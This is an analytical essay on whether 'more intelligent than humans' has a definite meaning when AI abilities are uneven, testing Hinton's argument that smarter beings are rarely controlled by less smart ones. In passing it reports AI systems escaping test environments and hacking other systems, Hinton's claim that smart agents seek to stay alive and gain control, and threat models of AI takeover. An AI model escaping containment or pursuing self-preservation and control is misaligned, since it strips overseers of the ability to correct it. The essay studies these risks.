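# Is "more intelligent than humans" well defined when AI abilities are uneven?

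## The claim that smarter beings are rarely controlled by less smart ones

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks (the kind of program behind AI chatbots), thinks that people may lose control of AI. One of his main reasons is that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas on 12 August 2025, the only model he could name of "a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent thing" was a mother controlled by her baby. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he therefore advised AI companies to stop trying to dominate their machines and to build in something like a maternal instinct, so that the machines would look after people they could easily overpower.

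This reasoning treats intelligence as a single quantity, like height. Current AI systems don't fit that picture well, because they hold far more information than any one person but also invent facts. With abilities this uneven, it is not obvious what "more intelligent than humans" means, or whether Hinton's warning requires the phrase to have a definite meaning.

Hinton has repeated the claim in wordings that differ slightly in meaning. In the first week of June 2026, on the Big Technology podcast, he asked the journalist Alex Kantrowitz how many examples he knew "where a much smarter thing is controlled by a much less smart thing". Kantrowitz answered "Zero". Mind Revolution's newsletter essay *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* prints the exchange, and Kantrowitz (2026) gives his own account of the interview in *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*. The most recent version comes from the Hinton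 Lectures in Toronto, which AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) dates to 9–11 November. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported that Hinton said there were "not many examples" in nature of a less intelligent system controlling more intelligent ones. He compared a person supervising a more intelligent AI to a five-year-old supervising an adult, and added that the gap in intelligence could be much greater.

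The November wording is the most cautious of the three, since a few counterexamples would not refute it. The June wording covers only large gaps in intelligence. The "zero" came from the interviewer, and Hinton himself accepts the baby as an exception. The June wording is also harder to apply, because anyone who uses it has to show that AI will be *much* smarter than people. That requires some measure of how far apart two minds are, as well as a judgment of which is smarter.

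Hinton has a reason for expecting the pattern to hold. According to a Hindi-language report by the news outlet Amar Ujala (2026), he said on the American television programme *Firing Line* that people are the most powerful creatures on Earth because of their brains, not their strength, and that they will lose control once AI has the better brain. Whether nature and history support his view is an empirical question, separate from what the claim means.

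### The argument in steps

Written out, the reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems will become more intelligent than humans.
2. Less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones.
3. Therefore humans will probably lose control.

Premise 2 is the control generalisation, and the three lines together are the control argument. The term "more intelligent" appears in both premises but not in the conclusion, and its only role is to connect the premises.

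Premise 1 is that AI is more intelligent than humans, and premise 2 is that beings are rarely controlled by less intelligent ones. Together they imply that humans probably won't control AI, but only if "more intelligent" means the same thing in both premises. Similarly, stronger chess players usually beat weaker ones, so Anna will probably beat Ben at chess if she is the stronger player. That doesn't follow if she is stronger only in the sense that she can lift heavier weights.

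Hinton's evidence for premise 1 concerns AI's lead in knowledge, in the speed of sharing it, and in mathematics, while his evidence for premise 2 concerns a different sort of superiority. For premise 1, he often points to how digital minds learn. Many copies of one neural network can each study different data and then average their weights, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns, so that every copy gains what each has learned. In the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he says digital minds are millions of times better than people at sharing information, and gives this as one reason chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. On the podcast with Kantrowitz, he pointed to AI progress on the conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős.

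His cases for premise 2 are different: a baby and its mother, a small child and an adult, and other animals and people. An adult knows more than a five-year-old, plans further ahead, reads other people better, can handle money and tools, and can go out and bring back help. The adult's lead is so broad that nobody has to ask which abilities count. An AI that is ahead of people in knowledge and mathematics but behind in some other respects is not obviously in the same position relative to people as the adult is to the child.

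Hinton's defenders have two ways to close that gap. They can argue that AI's leads will spread until it is ahead of people at nearly everything, in which case premise 1, which is a forecast, would come to mean what the cases for premise 2 suggest. Or they can argue that AI will lead in the particular abilities that settle who controls whom, even if it remains bad at other things. Hinton sometimes leans towards the second reply. Egan (2026) reported in *Godfather of AI* that Hinton told CNN at the next Ai4 conference, in August 2026, that he did not expect people to keep control by "just outthinking them so they can't escape". He is describing a narrow contest between the people who design a confinement and the system that looks for a way out of it.

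Even if "smarter" has one meaning throughout the argument, the "probably" in its conclusion assumes that the AI case is typical. The generalisation may hold for most pairs of beings but fail for a particular pair, and Hinton's maternal instinct proposal is meant to make AI an exception. He sees a second way for humans to stay in charge in the work of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wants to build systems that make predictions and give advice but take no actions of their own. Mind Revolution attributes part of Hinton's recent increase in optimism to Bengio's idea. Such a predictor could be more intelligent than its users and still leave them in charge, so the generalisation has to be about beings that act on goals. Hinton expects most advanced systems to do so. In the 2025 talk, he said that any smart agent will soon acquire two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control, because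 both help with almost anything else it is trying to do.

Some critics raise objections that don't address the link between the control argument's premises, so a reader could reject all three objections below and still doubt the argument. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not forecasting a specific event. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, the researcher Tim Dettmers doubts premise 1 because computing infrastructure may run into physical limits before it can power an AI far smarter than people. Fei-Fei Li, who shared a panel with Hinton in August 2026, called AI a tool, and if it is one, it is odd to ask whether it will escape its owner.

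### Profiles, jagged profiles and single scales

Whether the link between intelligence and control holds depends on how abilities are distributed within a mind. A capability profile lists how well a person or system performs on each of many kinds of task. A school report, for example, might show that a pupil has high marks in mathematics, middling ones in French and poor ones in sport, without rating the pupil overall.

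A profile of abilities is jagged when it is far above the human level on some tasks and below it on others. A pocket calculator is an extreme case, since it multiplies ten-digit numbers faster than any person but cannot read a shopping list. Nobody worries about whether calculators are more intelligent than people, partly because the question seems to have no good answer and partly because the answer would have no practical consequences. AI systems have a far broader range of abilities than calculators, but theirs are also uneven. Hinton told the audience at Ai4 in 2026 that chatbots can answer any question and "occasionally just make stuff up".

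A single scale orders things so that any two can be compared as more, less or equal. With height, for example, either one of two people is taller or they are the same height, and if Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, then Anna is taller than Carl. The control argument relies on such a scale when it speaks of more and less intelligent beings without saying what they are more or less intelligent at. A profile of different abilities doesn't by itself put every pair in order. Schools can turn reports into class rankings, but someone must first choose how to combine the marks.

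### What losing control means

The conclusion also contains an ambiguous term, "control". In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize writers on the subject for rarely defining control before discussing its loss. They define being in control as being able to set goals that one could plausibly attain, and then achieving those goals reliably. The outcome must not be inevitable, so people do not control the sunrise even though they can count on it. Success must not come from luck either, so a lottery winner was not in control of winning.

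Control in this sense always depends on who has it and at what level. The holder may be an individual, an organised group such as a company or a government, or humanity as a whole. Levels exist because some goals serve others. A firm that wants to stay in business, for example, has lower-level goals, such as keeping its website running. If the website goes down for a day, the firm can still be in control of whether it stays in business.

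In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, disclosed that their models had escaped the closed environments meant to hold them and hacked into other systems, and Meta disclosed a similar case in August. Hinton found the incidents "somewhat scary" and reasonably expects more of them. In each case a company lost control of a system during a single test, but humanity did not lose control. Paul Christiano, a researcher who gave the 2026 Hinton Lectures, gives a definition better suited to that larger loss in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). He defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth as people do now, and in which a person who tried to stop them would have no more success than a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

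Chin and colleagues draw a further line, between losing control of an AI system and losing the ability to get what people care about, such as a reliable supply of food. Writers often assume that the first leads to the second, they note, without showing how. Line 3 of the control argument therefore has two readings:

- 3a. Humans will probably not control the AI systems.
- 3b. Humanity will probably lose the ability to set its own goals and achieve them.

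The control generalisation supports 3a at most. Reaching 3b also requires the premise that AI systems outside human control will want things that conflict with what people want and will be able to prevail. Hinton partly supplies this premise with his remark about the subgoal of getting more control and his warning in Toronto that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things.

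Hinton's one exception shows why the two readings must be kept separate. A baby does not control its mother in any strong sense, since she decides where they live, what they eat and when they leave the house. But she wants the baby to thrive, so its crying reliably brings food. In the terms of Chin and colleagues, the baby gets its goals met without controlling the being that meets them, although it sets hardly any goals beyond the next feed. If humanity were in the baby's position, it would have lost control in sense 3a and kept only part of it in sense 3b. Neither reading amounts to extinction, which Hinton usually gives a 10 to 20 percent chance, well short of "probably".

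People can also lose control in sense 3b without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, where judges can no longer do their work reliably even though no AI has taken over their role. They conclude that AI far below superintelligence, a level of ability well beyond the human one, can already make people lose some control. Hinton means the larger loss that Christiano defines, which is the most worrying sense of "lose control" in the control argument.

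### Three questions that are easy to run together

How uneven AI abilities affect the control argument depends on three questions. Can anyone rank minds on a single scale of intelligence? If so, do AI systems rank above humans on it, or will they? And does the control argument need such a ranking?

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. If minds do fall on a single scale, AI might still be below people on it, or above an average adult and below a team of experts, and we would have to measure to find out. If no such scale exists, "AI is more intelligent than humans" is neither true nor false in general, and premise 1 fails as stated, but the worry behind it may still be justified. An AI that cannot fold laundry, and that no one can rank above or below a person overall, might still be better than any person at breaking into computers, persuading people and planning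 months ahead. Whether people could keep such a system under control is a clear question even without a single scale of intelligence.

The control argument requires M to hold between AI and humans in the same sense in which it holds for the pairs that support the generalisation. It does not require a scale that ranks every mind against every other, dolphins and chess programs included. M can hold between two minds in this sense even if many other minds cannot be compared.

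## When one mind can be ranked above another

Suppose a person and an AI system each take a mathematics test and a planning test, both scored out of 100. The person scores 50 on both, while the AI scores 90 in mathematics and 20 in planning. These numbers are invented, but real AI systems have similarly uneven abilities. The scores leave open which of the two is more intelligent. If the AI's planning score rose to 55, it would be ahead on both tests, and we could rank it above the person without deciding how much planning matters.

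One profile dominates another if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. The AI at 90 and 55 dominates the person. Neither the AI at 90 and 20 nor the person dominates the other, so the two are incomparable under dominance.

Dominance gives a partial order, which means that nothing ranks above itself, and if X ranks above Y and Y above Z, then X ranks above Z. In ancestry, for example, your grandmother ranks above your mother and your mother above you, but your cousin ranks neither above nor below you. A single scale meets the same conditions and also lets you compare any two things.

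Two minds can be incomparable without being equal. A better-educated person might score 60 on both tests. The AI, with scores of 90 and 20, is incomparable with this person as well as with the first. If "incomparable" meant "equal", both people would be equal to the AI and therefore to each other, but the better-educated person scores higher than the first on both tests.

Philosophers have reasoned the same way about choices in life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinetist, where neither career seems better. If the careers were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong. Such pairs are incommensurable as Rabinowicz defines the term in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, meaning that neither is better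 and they aren't equally good.

*The small improvement argument* (2008) disputes the inference. "Better than" may only be vague, as "bald" is, so that there is no settled fact about which career is better. That is different from it being settled that neither is better. On either view, nobody can simply declare the AI at 90 and 20 more intelligent than the person, and the AI at 90 and 55 is ahead on everything the tests cover.

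### Turning a profile into one number

An aggregate score combines a profile into one number by a chosen rule, most commonly a weighted average. If mathematics has weight w, between 0 and 1, and planning has weight 1 − w, the person scores 50 whatever w is. The AI scores 90w + 20(1 − w), or 20 + 70w, so it leads only if w is more than 3/7, or about 0.43. Raising the weight on mathematics from two fifths to one half therefore moves the AI from second place to first.

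People who weight two abilities equally can still disagree about which mind ranks higher. The arithmetic mean, which is half the sum of the two scores, gives the AI 55 and the person 50. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, gives the AI 42.4 and the person 50. A very low score reduces the geometric mean much more than the arithmetic mean, so the geometric mean suits cases where weakness in one ability makes another less useful. An AI that can prove theorems but cannot plan an afternoon may be such a case.

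| Rule | Person (50, 50) | AI (90, 20) | AI (90, 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 50 | 55 | 72.5 |
| Weighted average, 30% on mathematics | 50 | 41 | 65.5 |
| Geometric mean | 50 | 42.4 | 70.4 |
| Lower of the two scores | 50 | 20 | 55 |

The AI that scores 90 in mathematics and 55 in planning leads in every row. It would also lead the person, who scores 50 on both, under any rule where a better score on either test always raises the total. Raising the person's mathematics score from 50 to 90 and then their planning score from 50 to 55 gives the AI's scores, and the total goes up at both steps.

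The reverse also holds for weighted averages. If each side leads on some ability, whoever sets the weights can make either side win by putting nearly all the weight on an ability where that side leads. So "X dominates Y" is equivalent to "X beats Y whatever positive weights we choose", and the choice of weights affects the ranking only when neither side dominates.

In practice, people rule out some weights. If everyone agreed that mathematics deserves between 50 and 70 percent of the total, the AI at 90 and 20 would score between 55 and 69 points and lead under every accepted weighting. It still wouldn't dominate the person, but everyone would agree that it ranked higher. Excluding more weightings lets people rank more pairs.

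Profiles can be ranked without weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes what the philosopher James Griffin called trumping, in which any amount of one value outranks any amount of another. If planning trumped mathematics, the person would rank above the AI at 90 and 20, however good the AI was at mathematics. This rule puts every profile in order, but only because someone has made an extreme choice about what counts.

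Another approach is to count the tests that each side wins, which looks neutral. It can go in a circle. Suppose that three systems, A, B and C, take three tests and finish in these orders:

- mathematics: A, B, C
- planning: B, C, A
- translation: C, A, B

Suppose three systems, A, B and C, are tested in mathematics, translation and planning. A beats B in mathematics and translation, B beats C in mathematics and planning, and C beats A in planning and translation. If winning most of the tests ranks one system above another, then A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. This ranking is circular, so it isn't even a partial order, and no system is at the top.

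### How far apart two minds are

In June 2026, Hinton referred to a *much* smarter thing, but ranking one mind above another doesn't establish how much smarter it is. Similarly, the finishing order of a marathon doesn't show whether the winner led by a second or by half an hour.

That requires a scale with more structure. An ordinal scale gives only order. On an interval scale, equal steps represent equal amounts, so a rise from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is half as large as a rise from 100 to 120. "Twice as much" makes sense only on a ratio scale, which also has a true zero. Two degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one degree, because zero Celsius is the point where water freezes.

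A ranking lets us compare two gaps only when one contains the other. If A is above B and B is above C, the gap from A to C is wider than the gap from B to C. Hinton said in Toronto that an AI's lead over its supervisor could be much greater than an adult's over a five-year-old. The gap from adult to AI begins where the gap from child to adult ends, so neither contains the other. To say which is wider, we would need a unit that measures both.

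Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that AI capability has no natural unit. Measuring an ability, he says, means going from a score to what the test measures, and then from that to what we care about. Both steps usually preserve order, so a pupil who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four. But they don't preserve the size of the difference, and it would be absurd to call the first pupil 50 percent better at mathematics. Sprinting is an exception, since someone who takes twice as long over 100 metres is roughly half as fast. Football is more typical. Zinedine Zidane was better than an average professional, who is better than a child in a playground, but there is no scale for measuring those gaps.

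Lewis's most striking example uses time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At a 50 percent success rate, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability grew in proportion to the horizon, the step between these two models would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the same step is about 1.3. Both measures rank the models in the same order. Lewis leans towards doublings, partly because the time people need for a task also seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty, but he admits that the numbers are consistent with either measure.

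The lack of a unit also affects rankings when the profiles are mixed. If the examiners replace some easy planning questions with harder ones, the person might still score 50 while the AI scores 5 instead of 20. The AI's average would then fall from 55 to 47.5, moving it from first to second, even though the person was the better planner both before and after the change. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* describes this weakness in real tests, where the choice and weighting of tasks are often subjective and stretch some parts of the scale while squeezing others. Dominance avoids this problem because it depends only on who is ahead on each ability.

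Contests are a partial exception to Lewis's pessimism. Chess ratings can be used to calculate the chance that one player beats another, and they can be rescaled so that doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against anyone. This gives "much stronger" an exact meaning. The control argument is also about who prevails, but ratings come from many games under fixed rules, and nobody has a record of many contests for control between people and advanced AI. Ratings also assume that strength has one dimension, so they work less well for games in which, as in rock-paper-scissors, A tends to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A.

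Lewis allows that people can sometimes tell which of two gaps is larger without measuring them. In his view, the United States is less democratic than Iceland and more democratic than North Korea, and the gap with North Korea is clearly wider. It is harder to say whether China and Turkey differ more in how democratic they are than Turkey and Norway do. So "much more intelligent" can have a rough meaning when the difference is huge, but it isn't useful for smaller differences. Hinton's comparison with the five-year-old may one day be clearly true of some AI system, but we could know this only if the gap were wide.

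### The case against a linear scale

Lewis thinks we can often roughly rank minds even when we can't say how far apart they are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) go further in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They reject what they call the linear model, the assumption that we can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. In this model, AI progresses from narrow systems, which do one kind of thing, to general intelligence at about the human level, and then to superintelligence. Forecasts of an explosive rise in intelligence also depend on the model, because intelligence must be a quantity for it to rise this way.

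They start with the middle of the climb, the "human level", and make three complaints about it.

- It shifts. People once regarded mastery of chess as a peak of human intellect, and they stopped doing so when machines mastered it.
- It is vague, because nobody knows how to weigh different collections of strengths and weaknesses against each other. One could list every type of task, weight each type, and design a formula under which gross incompetence at something important pulls the total down, as the geometric mean does. The formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible formula would give a very different number.
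- It is arguably unprincipled. Apes presumably have general intelligence although they can't spell, so why aren't apes the standard? People learn languages easily, but they are poor at abstract logic, read slowly and can hold only a few things in mind at once. A standard that takes human abilities as its model favours whatever our species happens to do well.

The complaint about shifting seems to me the weakest. Perhaps people stopped treating chess as a test of intelligence because they discovered that a machine could play it superbly and do nothing else. That would be a good reason to drop the test, but it wouldn't show that no better test exists.

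Vagueness is a more serious problem, and it arises before anyone chooses weights, because someone has to decide what counts as one ability. In the toy example, equal weights put the AI ahead by 55 to 50. If mathematics is split into algebra and geometry, with the AI scoring 90 in each, and the three tests are weighted equally, the AI leads by 66.7 to 50. If planning is instead split into short-term and long-term planning, with the AI scoring 20 in each, the AI trails by 43.3 to 50, even though neither its abilities nor the person's have changed.

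Minds could be ranked on a single scale if one underlying capacity drove performance at everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one does, siding with the psychologist Howard Gardner, who holds that people are disposed to perform a number of specific intellectual operations and have no all-purpose mechanism. Whether scores on different tests rise and fall together is an empirical question, but even a strong pattern among people need not extend to machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, and that nobody concludes from this alone that the models have general intelligence.

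Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to several definitions in computer science. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. But there are enormously many possible goals and environments, and any way of sorting them into types and weighting the types is arbitrary. People fail in nearly all environments, including deep space, the ocean floor and the inside of a star. They can't sense electric fields in water or hover while they dodge a ball. A language model on a server in the desert with no power would also fail, and they think calling it stupid for that would be as unfair as a dolphin looking down on us for our swimming.

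Chilson and Schwitzgebel replace the ladder with a distinction between familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it thinks and acts as we do. AI is strange because it combines superhuman abilities with failures that few people would have. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls systems with this mix "savant" systems and doubts that AI must pass through a humanlike stage before it surpasses us. On a linear model, an AI that goes from below the human level to above it must at some moment match us overall, as a hiker climbing to a summit must pass the three-quarter mark by some route. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

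We can tell little about a system's overall capability from one silly error or one brilliant result. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has made a ridiculous error, but people fall for optical illusions, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence.

An AI's strangeness doesn't by itself prevent us from ranking it against humans, though. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), in discussing definitions of machine intelligence, points out that a radically non-human AI could still be compared with people on reasoning, planning, learning and scientific ability. If it worked in a wholly alien way but outdid us at all four, it would rank above us on that list. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case therefore depends mainly on the claim about goals and environments.

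### Clear cases at the extremes

That claim may prove too much. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017) parodies the usual arguments against superintelligence by applying them to size. It argues that "larger than a human" is meaningless because there are endlessly many ways to measure largeness, people themselves differ in height, weight and volume, and any machine will be larger than us by some measures and smaller by others. The parody works because a container ship is plainly larger than a person. There may be no good answer to whether a four-metre python is larger than an adult who outweighs it, but that doesn't make the ship's case doubtful.

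Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has seriously made the parodied argument that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has more than one dimension. Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University, made a similar point in the Axios article *AI's flawed human yardstick*. He pictured AI as one dot in a high-dimensional space of intelligence and called it silly to ask whether it is smarter or dumber than any other dot. But many dimensions do not by themselves rule out a ranking, since a dot that lies further along every axis than another ranks above it.

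The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives this reply to Kelly and adds another. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he observes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits, so people do not surpass chimpanzees in every mental ability. By Kelly's reasoning it would be meaningless to call us smarter than chimpanzees, which Russell says is "cold comfort" to a species that survives only because we allow it.

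The same is true of a person and a mouse. A mouse is better at finding food by scent, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reasonably count that as part of intelligence, since they count vision. Suppose that the person scores 95 in planning and 40 in finding food by scent, and the mouse scores 5 and 50. With weight w on planning and 1 − w on scent, the person leads by 90w − 10(1 − w), or 100w − 10, and so is ahead whenever planning gets more than a tenth of the weight. The person also leads on the geometric mean, by 61.6 to 15.8. We can therefore rank the person above the mouse without dominance, as long as everyone with a sensible view of intelligence would give planning more than a tenth of the weight.

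Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on this kind of agreement when they grant that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Judgments like that give us a partial order, and the only question is which pairs it covers. They are probably right that another plausible formula will always produce a very different number, but two formulas can give very different numbers and still rank the same mind first. I expect every plausible formula to rank a person above a mouse, but they don't all give the same ranking for the AI at 90 and 20.

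They could answer that "plausible" here means plausible to humans, and that a mouse would choose other weights. This is a good objection to any claim that people are more intelligent from a neutral point of view. It is weaker against the control argument, which doesn't depend on one. If planning helps a being get its way against another, and finding crumbs by scent doesn't, that is a reason other than human vanity to give planning more weight.

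Many comparisons fall between the clear cases. A writer for The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, argued that it isn't really meaningful to ask whether a dog, a crow or a chimpanzee is the most intelligent, since each has abilities that suit its own way of life. Some defenders of the control argument accept that such unclear cases exist but reply that AI will eventually be clearly ahead of humans. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a newsletter essay, compares AI reaching the human level to a growing child becoming smarter than a chimpanzee, which happens even though nobody can name the day. The essay proposes to call an AI generally intelligent once we can no longer find ways in which it is less capable than people. This standard is close to dominance, and the essay concedes that even an adult doesn't surpass a chimpanzee in literally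 every way.

Vagueness about the date is harmless, as the comparison with the child suggests, but the comparison also assumes that the AI is growing towards the clear region. A child's abilities improve together, along a path that billions of children have taken. A jagged system could improve enormously at its strengths and remain in the middle. If the AI at 90 and 20 raised its mathematics score to 100, it would still trail on the geometric mean, by 44.7 to 50. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some strengths as long as human and machine architectures differ. A commenter on the newsletter similarly predicts that even very skilled AI will go on doing some things that look incredibly dumb, but adds that a capable system will learn to work around its weak points, as people turn on the light before they enter a dark room. If so, a few low scores may matter less than an average of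 all the scores suggests.

Hinton's cases are as lopsided as the mouse case, so even if the generalisation about control is true of them, we can infer little from them about less lopsided pairs.

Defences of the clear cases can also be circular. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in thirty years and chimpanzees none, and that something about our brains has put the fate of the planet in our hands and not theirs. Russell's "cold comfort" also points to who has power over whom. If having the upper hand shows that we are smarter, then the smarter side is in control by definition, and chimpanzees are no evidence for Hinton's generalisation. Nobel Prizes, particle accelerators and new medicines are better evidence of intelligence for this purpose, because a species could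 produce them without ruling over any other. Facts could refute the generalisation only if "smarter" is defined without mentioning who is in charge.

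## Definitions that try to put minds on one scale

The best-known definitions of machine intelligence describe what a system can do or learn and leave out who is in charge, so they don't make the control generalisation true by definition. They differ on whether an AI that is far ahead of people at some things and behind at others is more intelligent than humans, and several don't settle the question.

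### Ahead at everything, or nearly everything

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine would beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best negotiator at negotiation. Because it would have to win by a wide margin at every intellectual activity, nobody has to decide how much mathematics matters compared with negotiation.

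Good's definition also sorts machines into only two groups, ultraintelligent and not. An AI that scores 90 in mathematics and 20 in planning falls into the same group as a thermostat, and the definition doesn't rank either of them against people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom loosened the condition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. "Virtually all" allows a few exceptions, and if there are only a few, the choice of weights hardly matters. For example, if an AI leads people by 40 points in most domains and trails them by 50 in the exceptions, a weighted average puts people ahead only if the exceptions receive more than four ninths of the total weight.

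The phrase doesn't specify how many exceptions are too many or which ones are acceptable, and the count depends on how someone divides abilities into domains. An AI that led in 97 of 100 domains would probably qualify whether it was poor at perfumery, pottery and birdsong or at planning, persuasion and learning from mistakes. People would have a much better chance of controlling it if it were weak at planning and persuasion.

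The phrase "of interest" does not specify whose interest counts or for what purpose. Leaving a domain off the list amounts to giving it a weight of zero. A list of domains for judging who will hold control would be shorter than a list of everything people enjoy or admire, and it would probably omit pottery.

Under Bostrom's definition, premise 1 of the control argument has a fairly clear meaning, because almost any weighting of abilities would rank a superintelligence above humans. But the premise then makes a strong prediction, and Hinton's evidence from knowledge and mathematics covers only a few of the domains the definition includes.

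### Levels and percentiles

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and their colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more graded approach, a grid called Levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence). The rows are levels of performance. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better, a "competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The columns separate narrow systems from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks.

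"Levels of AGI" puts AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, in the virtuoso row of its grid's narrow column, and the chatbots of 2023 in the emerging row of the general column. The grid is a partial order, so it doesn't rank either above the other, because AlphaGo is in a higher row and the chatbots are in a broader column.

Within the general column, a system is assigned the level it reaches on *most* tasks. This rule can produce odd rankings when abilities are uneven. For example, on a test of 100 tasks, one AI might reach the 99th percentile in 60 tasks and the 5th in the other 40, while another reaches the 95th percentile in all 100. If "most" means more than half, the first AI is rated a virtuoso and the second only an expert.

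In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) informally use "AGI" to mean the competent row, which is roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to be superhuman on many tasks, because current models already are. So a system they classify as "human-level" could still be far above or below people on individual tasks.

OpenAI's charter also relies on "most", defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition weights abilities by their value in the labour market. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd considers a hiring standard, under which people would prefer an AI to a human for almost any job, and thinks that AI clearly falls short of it. He calls current systems superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others, but allows that someone could still call Anthropic's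 model Claude Opus 4.6 an AGI if the label helped to pick out something important. Pay is also a poor guide to which abilities would help an AI resist its operators, since employers pay well for dentistry, which would help it little.

The 2026 framework *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* returns to something like dominance. It compares each system with a sample of people on ten cognitive faculties, such as reasoning and attention, and draws a profile. It distinguishes systems that score below the human median on at least one faculty, systems above the median on all ten, and systems at the 99th percentile on all ten. A stricter test would require the system to match the sample's top scorer on each faculty.

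This avoids weighing one faculty against another, but it groups very different systems together. An AI at the 99th percentile on nine faculties and slightly below the median on the tenth falls into the same group as an AI that is below the median on all ten. Weights are still needed within each faculty, because someone has to combine many test results into one score, and the framework's designers acknowledge that there are many ways to do so.

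### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as AGI if its cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built over decades by studying which test scores tend to go together. They take ten broad abilities from the map, adapt tests of them for machines and score each out of ten, for a total out of 100.

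| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Decoding words, understanding and composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
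| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and higher on seven. It therefore dominates the older OpenAI model.

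The total score makes it harder to compare an AI with people because each ability is capped at ten points. An AI that outdoes every mathematician earns the same ten points as one that can merely solve the test problems. A score of 100 means that the AI at least matches the human standard on every ability tested. A score of 57 means that it falls short somewhere, but the total does not reflect how far it exceeds the standard elsewhere. The total therefore cannot show whether a jagged system is more or less intelligent than a person. Hendrycks and colleagues describe current AIs as narrower than well-educated people overall and "far smarter on some specific tasks".

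A perfect score requires mastering everything on the list, which is a higher bar than having a college degree. A real graduate who was bad at calculus and had a poor sense of rhythm would also lose points, so a score of 57 does not mean 57 percent of an ordinary graduate's ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they say that other choices could be reasonable. The choice affects the score considerably. GPT-5 would score about 66 percent if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double, but about 52 percent if only long-term memory storage did. Under the geometric mean, which is zero if any one ability scores zero, GPT-5 would score zero.

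The weights given to individual skills within the ten abilities matter even more for the control argument. Planning counts for one point out of 100, the same as keeping a musical beat or moving a mouse pointer accurately. The sample planning problem is to arrange flights and stays for a 14-day trip to three European cities, and GPT-5 earns the full point. A test of whether an AI could outmanoeuvre its operators over several months would be very different.

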